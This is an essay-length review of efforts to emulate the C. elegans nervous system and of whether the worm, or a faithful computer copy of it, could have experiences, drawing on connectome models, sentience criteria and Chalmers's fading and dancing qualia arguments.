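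In one stretch of RIA's long fibre, calcium rises when the head bends towards the belly, and in another stretch it rises when the head bends towards the back. Calcium also falls along the whole fibre when an attractive smell appears and rises when the smell goes away. This change adds to the head-bend signals. RIA appears to inhibit the motor neurons that bend the head, so when an attractive smell fades during a bend towards the belly, the belly side gets the most inhibition and the worm swings its head back the other way. Researchers have since filmed the head-bend signals in freely crawling worms, using the equipment described in *An epifluorescence microscope design for naturalistic behavior and cellular activity*.

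Suppose that a bend adds 1 unit of activity to one stretch and the loss of a smell adds 1 unit to both. If the smell fades during a bend towards the belly, the belly stretch is at 2 and the back stretch at 1. During a bend towards the back, the values are swapped. A model neuron with a single voltage would have only the total, which is 3 in both cases, so its output couldn't control which way the worm turns.

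To test whether this affects the worm's behaviour, Ouellette and colleagues placed worms between a stream of attractive odour and a stream of plain liquid. Ordinary worms kept their heads in the odour more than in the plain liquid. Worms whose RIA neurons could not release transmitter showed no preference, and neither did worms given a drug that abolishes the head-bend signals.

But worms without RIA can still find the source of a smell. They use a cruder method, crawling in roughly random directions and turning more often when the smell gets weaker. A simulation that lacked RIA's two-part signal might therefore look successful to someone who checked only whether it reached its food. Nobody knows how many other neurons work like RIA, according to *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

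### Predicting activity from recordings

If the wiring is not enough, a program could instead learn the patterns of activity from recordings of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons at once. One large dataset covers about 60 freely moving worms, with some 150 head neurons recorded in each for 16 minutes at fewer than two images per second.

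In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of artificial neural network to predict the neurons' future activity. The networks learned from the first half of each recording and predicted the second half. Their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. For one type of network, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the trend to 30 times the existing data.

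A network could do well on this test without containing anything like the worm's circuit. For example, *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that infers a worm's movements from neural recordings it was not trained on. To keep the problem manageable, the modellers treated the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. The model is useful for decoding the worm's movements and studying how to control them, but it does not represent how one neuron acts on another.

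*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* comes closer to testing causes. It stimulates the neurons of a simulated movement circuit one at a time, records how much each of the others responds, and compares the results with the map from Randi and colleagues.

### The fly models

The best-known recent brain models are of fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation built on a complete wiring diagram of the fly brain. Mineault explains how little they added to it. Every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and timing, and the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ was

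$$w_{ij}=\kappa A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and $\kappa$ is a single constant that the team found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) became active too, as they do in a real fly.

The model had only one adjustable number for the whole brain, which left little room to tune it to the right answer. Its success is therefore good evidence that the wiring explains much of the feeding circuit's behavior, but not that the same holds for the whole brain. The simulation left out the differences between neurons, had no body, and could not learn. Shiu has said clearly that it is extremely simplified.

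Curiously, wiring alone is a much better predictor in a fly than in a worm with only 302 neurons. This may be partly because the tests differ, since predicting a few chosen circuits is easier than predicting every pair of neurons. But Randi and colleagues also suggest that drifting peptides may suit *C. elegans* particularly well because they have so little distance to cover in such a small animal, so the smallest nervous system may not be the easiest to copy from its wiring.

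In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it moving in a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a fly connectome, part of a model of the fly's visual system and an existing simulated body. It joined them using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error to increase a reward. Eon did not publish the details. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that a random network, connected to the body in the same way, might make it walk just as well. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

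Programmers built the game-playing virtual flies of September 2026 on a new connectome of a male fly, which includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Earlier brain-only connectomes lacked this link. In principle, it lets a modeller run signals from the senses through the brain to the muscles, but Mineault considers that still a research problem. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome irrelevant. As with Shiu's model, the connectome provided the number of synapses between two cells but not the delay or current of the connection, or the electrical properties of either cell.

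### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues tested Turaga's suspicion in an experiment, the "digital sphinx". They had started the work in December 2025 and posted it about two weeks after Eon's announcement. The journal eLife published it with reviews in August 2026.

Tuthill and colleagues made assumptions about how the worm's neurons respond, kept their model of those neurons fixed and fed it signals from a simulated fly's body. They trained only a separate network, which turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. They rewarded this network whenever the legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies, and continued until the simulated fly walked convincingly.

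Tuthill and colleagues explain the result by reservoir computing, in which a fixed network turns its inputs into many different patterns of activity and a trained readout picks out the useful ones. The fixed network doesn't have to suit the task as long as its patterns are varied enough. If this explanation is right, a random network would have worked as well as the worm's.

They did not test this, however, and the reviewers objected. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome or some other simple system. Two others pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic waves, so the worm's wiring may have contributed a rhythm that the trained network adapted for legs. Walking might also be an unusually easy case, and navigating by sight might be harder to achieve with a worm's connectome.

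These are fair criticisms of the explanation, but they hardly affect the main lesson. Even if the worm's circuits did supply a rhythm, the walking fly was not a faithful copy of a fly or of a worm. How much a lifelike performance should count can be put in terms of Bayes' rule. Let $F$ mean that the copy is faithful and $W$ that it walks convincingly. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid W)}{P(\text{not }F\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(W\mid \text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}.$$

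Suppose that a faithful copy would walk 95 per cent of the time and that an unfaithful one, because of its training, would walk 90 per cent of the time. Seeing a copy walk would then multiply the odds that it is faithful by only about 1.06, so walking is very weak evidence. Shiu's sugar experiment is stronger evidence, because a model with a badly wrong wiring diagram and one adjustable constant would presumably seldom have activated the right neurons.

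Everybody knew that the sphinx was nonsense because it had the wrong animal's brain. One of the reviewers asked how Tuthill and colleagues could have told from the finished model whether it meant anything if they had used a fly's connectome and got the same walk. Another reviewer suggested counting the neurons the solution uses, since the sphinx used a great many, but nobody has shown that this separates good models from bad ones. One partial remedy is to leave out the training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes such a model, and whatever an untrained model does must come from the wiring and from what the modellers assumed about the cells.

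### What a copy would have to get right

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. BAAIWorm meets most of them.

| Requirement | BAAIWorm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Includes nearly all the neurons | 136 of about 300, or 45 per cent | Fails |
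| Follows an accurate map of the synapses | Uses the connectome, but an optimiser chose the properties of the synapses | Passes in part |
| Has different types of cell | Five neurons match recordings; the rest have values set by functional group | Passes, roughly |
| Treats each neuron as at least a single electrical unit | Divides each neuron into many compartments | Passes |
| Runs at the speed of nerve impulses | Calculates the opening and closing of ion channels | Passes |

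The minimum share of neurons a model must include is 90 per cent in the survey's full text and 95 per cent in its online summary, and BAAIWorm falls far short of both. OpenWorm's standard model includes every neuron but does not meet the requirement for cell types.

Zanichelli and colleagues intend the list only as a minimum. It does not mention learning or neuropeptides, so a copy that could never learn might qualify. A copy with one voltage per neuron would also qualify, even though it could not reproduce the RIA neuron. They also scored existing models of several animals from 0 to 3 on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten.

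In Asterisk, Michael Skuhersky, who works on simulating the worm, proposes a test of faithfulness. The simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and its behavior should not drift away from a real worm's over time.

Testing a model requires disturbing the neurons, because a model that mistakes a shared input for a direct connection can still match hours of undisturbed recordings perfectly. If an experimenter activates one neuron alone, its partner will respond only if the first neuron drives it, so the mistaken model will wrongly predict a response. The disturbances also need to be ones that the modellers did not use to build the model, since it might otherwise pass only because it was fitted to those results.

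Taken literally, Skuhersky's second condition is too strict, because chaos can make even a perfect copy drift from its original. Haspel and colleagues' version is more workable. They would run hundreds of simulations, with values drawn from the range measured in real worms, and check that the simulated worms vary about as much as hundreds of living ones do.

### Measuring the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues also propose a way to get the data. They think OpenWorm began in the right direction, but that nobody had done experiments designed to supply the data it needed. Neural properties can't be inferred from behaviour, or even from ordinary neural activity, because many different sets of properties produce the same behaviour or activity.

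They plan to treat each neuron and muscle cell as a function that turns the past activity of its input cells into its own activity, and to measure that function by stimulating the input cells with light. They estimate that a single automated setup could test about 50,000 worms a year, which allows about ten minutes per worm if the machine never stops. At the pace of Randi and colleagues, that is enough time for some 20 stimulations per worm, or about a million stimulations a year.

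A million experiments would be plenty to cover the roughly 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons. But neurons combine their inputs, so the effect of stimulating two cells together may differ from the sum of their separate effects, and there are about 4.5 million possible groups of three. Researchers would have to test a sample of the combinations and use machine learning to predict the rest. They could divide the experiments among several setups.

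At a minimum, Haspel and colleagues want the finished model to crawl, steer, turn, feed, lay eggs and defecate as a worm does, and to respond correctly to any stimulation. They hope to capture learning eventually, but they leave it off this list because it takes too long compared with the experiments. A model that met only these requirements would therefore not be a fully faithful copy.

It would also reproduce how the worm's neurons affect one another, but only the results of what happens inside each neuron. The measured functions would include the effects of neuropeptides without representing the peptides themselves, and a function with a single output would miss the separate signals within the RIA neuron. Haspel and colleagues list the resolution needed for such signals among their open questions. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that the group had not published a funding proposal.

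## Whether the living worm is conscious

A faithful copy can inherit an experience from the worm only if the worm has one. A worm cannot report what it feels, so biologists and philosophers look for behaviour and brain activity that accompany experience in people, then ask whether something that felt nothing could show them too. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, suggest comparisons with plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a working cerebrum, and people in unaware states. If any of these can do what the worm does, the worm's behaviour is poor evidence of feeling.

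In *The Conscious Nematode*, Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) assessed the worm for six features that theories of consciousness treat as important. They found evidence that its whole brain switches between distinct states and that it combines information from different senses. They were less sure about flexible evaluation and a sense of its own body, and they could not tell whether it has selective attention or represents objects in the world.

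### Harm and its after-effects

The worm detects harm. A pair of sensory neurons called ASH responds to several kinds of danger, including harsh chemicals and solutions concentrated enough to dry the worm out, and makes it back away. Biologists call the detection of harmful stimuli nociception, and it need not involve feeling. For example, people often pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel pain.

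The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, explains how much nociception can do without pain. Nociceptors become more sensitive around an injury, so an animal may protect a wound without feeling pain. In rats, the spinal cord alone can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. Irvine also points out that a good measure of how much pain an animal feels may be useless for showing that it can feel pain at all. Researchers score rats' pain from changes in their eyes, whiskers and cheeks, which works because they already assume that rats feel pain. These changes are reflexes, and would prove little in an animal whose capacity for pain was in doubt.

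A reaction that long outlasts its cause looks less like a reflex. Ling Fei Tee and colleagues gave worms a five-second electric shock while they were on food. The worms sped up two- to threefold and kept moving fast for more than a minute after the current stopped. Neuropeptides helped determine how long the response lasted. Tee and colleagues suggested the response might be a simple form of emotion, akin to fear. But a signal lingering in the worm's body would keep it moving whether or not it was afraid.

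### Learning

Worms learn from experience in several ways. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis of decision-making* describes how they stop responding to a smell that never leads to food. They initially prefer the smell of one harmful bacterium to that of a harmless one, but learn to avoid the harmful one after exposure to it. *What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) cites an experiment in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze and still took the right route when the food cues were gone.

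Learning alone is weak evidence of consciousness, because very simple systems can learn. Birch mentions experiments in which researchers reproduced a simple form of learning from reward in a single sea slug neuron, outside the animal. He prefers to look for kinds of learning that people seem to manage only when they are aware of what they are learning about. One candidate is trace conditioning, where a gap separates a signal from the thing it predicts, as when a tone stops and a puff of air hits the eye a second later.

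Becerra and colleagues mention some evidence of second-order learning in worms, in which an animal learns to value a cue because it accompanies another cue it already values. This is more demanding than learning to avoid a bad smell. They still consider flexible evaluation only a possibility in worms.

### Sleep, anaesthetics and the whole brain

In 2015 Saul Kato and colleagues recorded about a hundred neurons at once in the heads of immobilised worms. Many took part in a single pattern of activity, which cycled through states corresponding to crawling forwards, backing up and turning. Annika Nichols and colleagues later found that most of the brain goes quiet when a worm sleeps, while a few neurons stay active. So the worm's brain does more than run separate reflexes, and it has something like distinct waking and sleeping states.

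Anaesthetics also affect the worm much as they affect people. In 2018 Mehraj Awal and colleagues studied the neurons that control crawling in 31 worms kept in air with 0, 4 or 8 per cent isoflurane, a gas that doctors use on people. Without the gas, activity in the neurons for backing up rose and fell together, while activity in a neuron for crawling forwards did the opposite. At 4 per cent the worms stopped moving, but their neurons stayed active, fluctuating erratically and losing their coordination. At 8 per cent the signals also became weaker.

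General anaesthesia disrupts communication within the human brain too, and people lose consciousness when it does. Concluding that the worm loses something similar assumes that it was conscious before it was anaesthetised. Anaesthetics also stop a Venus flytrap from closing, though few people think the plant loses consciousness.

### Crossing a barrier when hungry

The most discussed evidence comes from Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*. They made worms choose between safety and the smell of food. They drew a ring of concentrated fructose, 1 centimetre wide, on a dish of agar 5 centimetres across. Fructose at that concentration pulls water out of a worm and can kill it. They placed two drops of diacetyl, whose smell leads worms to food, outside the ring. They let the ring soak in for five minutes,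 put ten worms in the middle, and counted how many had left fifteen minutes later.

When the ring contained fructose at 2 moles per litre, about 30 per cent of the worms crossed it without the food smell diacetyl, and 80 per cent crossed with it. Mutants that could not detect diacetyl showed no such increase. At 3 moles per litre, well-fed worms stayed inside even when they could smell food, but about half crossed after an hour without food, and more crossed after five hours.

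Ghosh and colleagues then worked out how an hour of hunger changes the choice. ASH detects the fructose and, through other cells, excites a pair of neurons called RIM. The smell of food inhibits RIM by a different route. When RIM is active enough, it releases tyramine, a chemical relative of adrenaline, which drifts to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose, so ASH excites RIM further. Hunger weakens this loop by inhibiting RIM.

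They also built a computer model of the circuit. In simplified form, with $R$ for the activity of RIM, it works like this:

$$R = (1+T)\,s - d - h.$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the fructose signal, $d$ the strength of the smell, $h$ the effect of hunger, and $T$ the extra sensitivity that tyramine gives to ASH. $T$ stays at zero until $R$ passes a threshold, then builds up over minutes. Because of this threshold, a modest effect of hunger can make a large difference to the outcome. Suppose $s=1$, $d=0.3$ and the threshold is 0.5. In a fed worm, $h=0$ and $R$ starts at 0.7, so tyramine begins to build up. If $T$ reaches 0.5, $R$ climbs to 1.2 and the worm will probably turn back. In a hungry worm with $h=0.3$, $R$ is only 0.4, so the loop never starts and the worm is more likely to cross.

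Several experiments support this account. Fed mutants that could not make tyramine, or lacked a particular receptor for it, crossed the stronger ring as hungry worms do. Restoring the receptor in ASH made the mutants that lacked it cautious again. When Ghosh and colleagues silenced RIM in fed worms, about half of them crossed. When they added tyramine to the dish, worms that had gone hungry for an hour behaved like fed worms. They fitted the model only to fed worms, but inhibiting RIM in the model roughly reproduced the effects of hunger.

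Even mutants that lacked the receptor became bolder after five hours without food, so hunger must also act through pathways outside the loop. *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* describes one such pathway that starts in the gut, and *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* describes how an infection can cancel the effect of hunger.

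RIM has no synapses onto ASH, so a copy of the worm with only the connections in its wiring diagram would lack this loop and would probably be too bold when fed.

### Whether the worm weighs its options

Many researchers treat such behaviour as a sign of sentience. An animal that puts up with more harm for a larger reward seems to be weighing one against the other, and pleasure and pain could be the common scale it uses. In 2022 Andrew Crump, Birch and others included these "motivational trade-offs" in a list of eight criteria for sentience (set out in a commentary by Irvine, 2022). Crabs meet at least three of these and have gained legal protection in Britain partly as a result. Zalucki and colleagues say the worm meets five.

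| Criterion | Does the worm meet it, on Zalucki and colleagues' count? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Yes | Birch agrees |
| Brain regions that combine the senses | Yes | Irvine sees little central processing |
| Links from nociceptors to those regions | Not counted | ASH does connect to neurons that combine several senses |
| Painkillers or the body's own chemicals change its responses | Yes | Mason and Lavery find this in organisms that feel nothing |
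| Motivational trade-offs | Yes | Depends on what counts as weighing |
| Flexible protection of an injury | Not counted | Would include tending a wound |
| Learning by association | Yes | Includes learning to avoid a harmful bacterium |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | Not counted | Would show that the animal values relief |

In her 2020 paper, Irvine assumes that worms aren't sentient, because they have so few neurons and so little central processing, and infers that something must be wrong with criteria that they can meet. She admits that the assumption may beg the question. Somebody who trusted the criteria more than she does could conclude from them that worms feel pain.

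Birch rejects both conclusions. If worms met many of the criteria, he would call them sentience candidates and wouldn't find that absurd, but he doubts that they meet any beyond the first. He counts a trade-off as evidence of sentience only when the animal represents what it stands to gain or lose. A hermit crab that puts up with stronger shocks to keep a better shell seems to have some record of the shell's quality. He argues that the worm just becomes less sensitive to danger when it is hungry, which he attributes to a single inhibitory synapse between a neuron that detects the threat and one that registers hunger.

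Birch's description of the worm as driven by immediate stimuli is a little too simple. Ghosh and colleagues found that the signal to ASH does not cross a synapse, and that RIM receives opposing signals from the fructose and the smell, so the worm's brain has a place where danger counts against food. The tyramine also builds up over minutes, and they suggest that it serves as a kind of memory of recent danger.

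But his main objection still holds. The worm senses the fructose and the smell as it crawls, and the circuit adds up the signals it is getting. The worm could do this without representing what lies beyond the ring or what would happen if it crossed. Mason and Lavery also note that organisms without sentience can change their reactions when they are short of food.

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) uses bumblebees to show what better evidence would look like. The bees chose between a cool feeder and an unpleasantly hot one that sometimes held sweeter food. They had to decide before landing, when they could neither feel the heat nor taste the sugar, so they must have relied on memory. Ten bees in a smaller follow-up made the same choices when the feeders were empty. Even this would not prove sentience, since nobody knows whether people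 can make such trade-offs unconsciously. But worms could take a similar test, such as choosing between two paths after learning what lies at the end of each.

Some evidence suggests that worms do more than Birch allows. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) offered worms patches of bacteria that were easier or harder to eat, and found that the harder patches appealed to them less. Dopamine, which also affects such choices in mammals, seems to be involved. The paper also cites earlier work in which worms' choices between foods satisfied the tests that economists use for consistent preferences. However, a worm might make these choices by giving up sooner on a patch that is harder to eat, without ever comparing the two. The results are a good reason to look for stored values in the worm's brain, but they don't yet show that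 it has them.

Zalucki and colleagues go further, concluding from a different trade-off that trade-offs are no sign of experience in worms. Hungry worms take longer than fed ones to stop when they meet octanol, a smell they avoid. Zalucki and colleagues drew on experiments that removed, silenced or activated particular neurons, and traced this delay to two types of sensory neuron and three types of interneuron (neurons that connect other neurons). The circuit resembles one for a stretch reflex in the mammalian spinal cord, and that reflex works without awareness.

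This is a good argument against inferring experience from that behaviour alone, but a weaker argument that worms feel nothing. If a worm has experiences, they may depend on much more of its brain than the smallest circuit that can produce one response, just as a person's experience of pain depends on more than the reflex that moves the hand. Zalucki and colleagues add that once we know the circuit for a behaviour, it is unclear what is left for experience to explain, but the same reasoning would apply to a human if we had a complete diagram of their circuits.

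### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch has two categories for animals whose sentience is uncertain. A system is a **sentience candidate** if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and ignoring that possibility in decisions affecting it would be irresponsible. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An **investigation priority** does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

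He puts nematodes in the second category, with spiders, snails and insect larvae, and adult insects in the first. Nematodes don't qualify for the first category because the evidence beyond nociception is weak, but they remain a priority because nobody knows how small a nervous system can be and still support experience.

Neither category is an estimate of how likely an animal is to be sentient. An animal can fail to be a candidate because nobody has run the right experiments, which is largely the case for snails. Biologists have, by contrast, studied the worm for decades, but they have seldom designed their experiments to look for sentience.

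### What theories of consciousness imply

The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that insects are conscious and nematodes are not. In their view, basic experience in mammals comes from the midbrain, which combines information about the body and its surroundings into a single model of an animal moving through space. In insects, a structure called the central complex and its neighbours seem to do the same job. They argue that nematodes have no such model. A hungry worm follows local cues and searches at random, whereas an insect can return directly to where it found food before.

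Zalucki and colleagues object that the worms in the T-maze also went where they had found food, so Barron and Klein ought to count them as conscious. But a worm could solve the maze without a map by learning to turn one way when it felt a certain surface. A better test would be to start the worm from a new place and see whether it took a new route to the same spot. The theory's starting point is also controversial, as Brian Key, one of Zalucki's co-authors, thinks that experience requires a cortex, which would rule out insects as well.

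The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose "unlimited associative learning" as a sign of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli and new sequences of actions, connect events across a gap in time, and revise what it has learned when the value of a stimulus or action changes. They argue that all this requires most of the ingredients of consciousness, so an animal that can do it must have them. They attribute the ability to vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, but not to nematodes.

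Zalucki and colleagues apply an earlier, looser version of the view, from 2007, and conclude that worms would pass because they combine their senses and learn flexibly. Worms have shown some of the abilities that the fuller version requires, perhaps including second-order learning, but nobody has shown that they have all of them. Ginsburg and Jablonka offer the full set as a sign that consciousness is present, so failing the test would not prove that it is absent.

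According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to enter a central workspace, which then broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, including systems for memory, evaluation and action. Parts of this description fit the worm. Its interneurons form a densely connected bottleneck, about a fifth of its most stable connections run back from interneurons to sensory neurons, and signals about its movement reach much of its brain. But nobody has found a competition for entry. If every strong signal simply adds to the worm's next movement, the worm has a sort of broadcasting but no workspace. The theory's supporters have also not said how simple a workspace can be, so the theory gives no firm answer about the worm.

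Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors that state. Some versions clearly exclude the worm. Weir reports in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that Edmund Rolls links sentience to brain mechanisms that only primates have. Hakwan Lau's version is less demanding. It requires a mechanism that determines whether a sensory signal reflects the outside world, the brain's own activity or noise, and Lau accepts that very simple robots might be conscious if they had such a mechanism.

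The worm's brain does send copies of its movement commands to other neurons, which could help it to tell the effects of its own movement from changes in the world. That is still far from telling perception from imagination. Lau also requires the judgement to guide an agent with beliefs, desires and plans, and it takes a generous definition of those words to include a worm. His theory probably gives a negative verdict, though one that depends on what the worm's neurons do rather than on how few it has. (Integrated information theory asks about the nervous system's physical causal structure instead, and could give a tiny brain some experience.)

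### Assuming that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed in 2024 that scientists stop asking which animals are conscious, assume that all of them are, and study how their consciousness works. According to *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, a summary by the research group Faunalytics, part of her argument is that the present method cannot show that an animal isn't conscious, because many signs count in favour of consciousness and none count against it. Researchers also keep adding new signs, so every animal could eventually qualify as conscious.

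Andrews also objects that when animals such as *C. elegans* show a supposed sign of consciousness, researchers tend to dismiss it because they have already decided that these animals are not conscious. Irvine's argument has this form. Andrews thinks the worm clearly meets four of the eight criteria, even without counting trade-offs.

She is right that an assumption about worms should not decide which evidence counts. But we can discount some of the evidence without assuming anything about worms. Mason and Lavery dismiss certain signs because severed spinal cords or unaware people show them, and that would be a good reason even if every worm were conscious.

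It is also hard to see why the assumption should cover all animals and nothing else. Sponges are animals and have no neurons. *Animal sentience*, a 2022 review, describes how a paramecium, a single-celled organism that is not an animal, backs away from harmful chemicals and fires off defensive threads. Most people would say that it feels nothing because it has no nervous system. The review points out that they must then explain why lacking a nervous system rules out feeling when lacking a cortex does not. Andrews would similarly need to explain why the assumption covers only animals.

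Her proposal may still be a good way to organise research, because it would encourage biologists to look for experience in animals whose brains they can study in full. But because it is a working assumption, it cannot be used as evidence that the worm has any experience for a copy to reproduce.

### What each answer implies for the copy

If the worm feels nothing, then according to both computational functionalism and biological naturalism, a perfect simulation of it should feel nothing either. Even proof that the simulation felt nothing would therefore not settle whether a computer can have experiences.

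If the worm does feel something, a detector of experience could test whether a faithful copy does too. Detecting experience in the worm but not in the copy would show that copying the worm's causal organisation at that level of detail is not enough to produce experience. If the detector registered the same experience in both, that would be strong evidence against biological naturalism.

Without a detector, one has to combine two uncertain judgements. Let $w$ be the probability that the worm is conscious and $k$ the probability that a faithful copy would keep its experience if it were. The probability that the copy has inherited an experience is then

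$$P = w \times k.$$

Somebody who gives the worm a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and is undecided about whether a copy of a conscious animal would also be conscious ($k$ at 50 per cent), should put $P$ at 5 per cent. A convinced functionalist with the same view of the worm, but with $k$ at 100 per cent, could put $P$ no higher than 10 per cent. Hardly anybody doubts that a mouse is conscious, so nearly all of the disagreement about a copied mouse would be about $k$.

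## The case that a faithful copy would keep whatever experience the worm has

Computational functionalists would set $k$ at 100 per cent, because they think a faithful copy of a conscious animal must be conscious too. The best-known argument for their view is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. The argument relies on people being able to judge what they see and feel, so it is much less clear what it proves about a worm.

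### From Putnam to Chalmers

Some philosophers of the mid-twentieth century identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that creatures with very different bodies can presumably share a mental state such as pain. He thought this "overwhelmingly probable" (quoted in Cao, 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). If so, pain can't be one particular state of a human brain. Putnam's alternative, functionalism, defines pain by its role, as a state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Whatever plays that role is pain, whether in a person or an octopus. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organisation is a computation, which a suitable machine could also carry out.

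An octopus has living neurons, though, so its pain would be weak evidence about silicon. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a more direct argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. He leaves out what the parts are made of. Applied to the worm, the argument goes like this:

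1. Two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain and in corresponding states, have the same experiences.
2. A computation can reproduce the organisation of the worm's nervous system at that grain.
3. A computer running a faithful copy carries out that computation, and so has that organisation.
4. Therefore the computer has whatever experiences the worm has, and none if the worm has none.

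Premise 1 is Chalmers's "principle of organizational invariance". He defends it as a law of nature and accepts that a world where it fails is at least conceivable. Cao objects to premise 2. John Searle, for one, denies that running a program is ever enough to produce a mind.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers begins by supposing that premise 1 is false, and that a silicon copy of a person would have no qualia.

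In a thought experiment by Chalmers, a person at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd and has a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals in the same way. The surgeon then replaces its neighbour, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons remain. At every stage the person says and does what they would have without the chips. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that the final system, which he calls Robot, feels nothing, so the experience must have disappeared along the way.

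The experience could have disappeared all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then wipe out a whole field of vivid experience, and swapping that neuron back and forth would switch the experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps and any cut-off would be arbitrary.

Or experience could have faded gradually. Joe, who is partway through the change, then sees a tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and his headache has become a mild twinge. But he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about his throbbing head. He even believes what he says, if believing is a matter of how his brain functions. Searle suggested that such a patient might notice the loss and be unable to report it. Chalmers replies that with the brain's organisation unchanged, the patient could not form the new thought. Joe would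 therefore be rational and attentive but completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that Robot is conscious.

People sometimes give a simpler version of the argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which opposes the argument, presents it as an induction in which replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing all of them makes none. The same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, from the premise that taking a single grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers's version avoids this mistake because he allows that experience might fade by degrees, and objects only to what experience would be like in the middle of the series.

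### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument would show at most that Robot experiences something. Robot might still see blue where the original person saw red. Chalmers intends his second argument to rule this out.

Suppose that the person sees red and the silicon copy sees blue, and that the brain is replaced with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten steps too small to notice can't lead from red to blue, so at least one step must change the colour by enough to notice. Now suppose that a silicon equivalent of the tenth replaced at that step is installed in the person's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original. Flipping the switch would change the colour they see. If it were flipped repeatedly while they looked straight at an apple, the colour would alternate, but they would notice nothing because their organisation would stay the same throughout.

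Chalmers admits that his argument doesn't rule out differences in experience too slight to notice. It also doesn't rule out an effect of speed, because a circuit that runs much slower than the brain can't stand in for part of it. He sees no reason why speed should matter when nothing else does, but the argument leaves that possibility open for a worm simulation that takes an hour to compute each second of neural activity.

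Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that the scenario is absurd, because introspection might well miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same after the switch. In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the more convincing argument, but Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers has since come to prefer the fading qualia argument.

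### Replacing the worm's 302 neurons

Suppose that a worm at the edge of the fructose ring feels something unpleasant, and that a worm with 302 chips instead of neurons would feel nothing. Replacing the neurons one at a time would produce 301 worms in between, each with some neurons and some chips. Each replacement would change about a third of one per cent of the nervous system, and all of these worms would back away from fructose, follow the smell of food and learn as the original does.

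If the experience fades, the worm with 151 chips feels something milder than the original. Joe's situation seemed absurd because he was sure that his head was throbbing. The worm has no opinion about its discomfort, so it cannot have a mistaken one. Chalmers's premise does not cover the worm, because he claims only that conscious beings "with the appropriate conceptual sophistication" can judge their experiences reasonably well.

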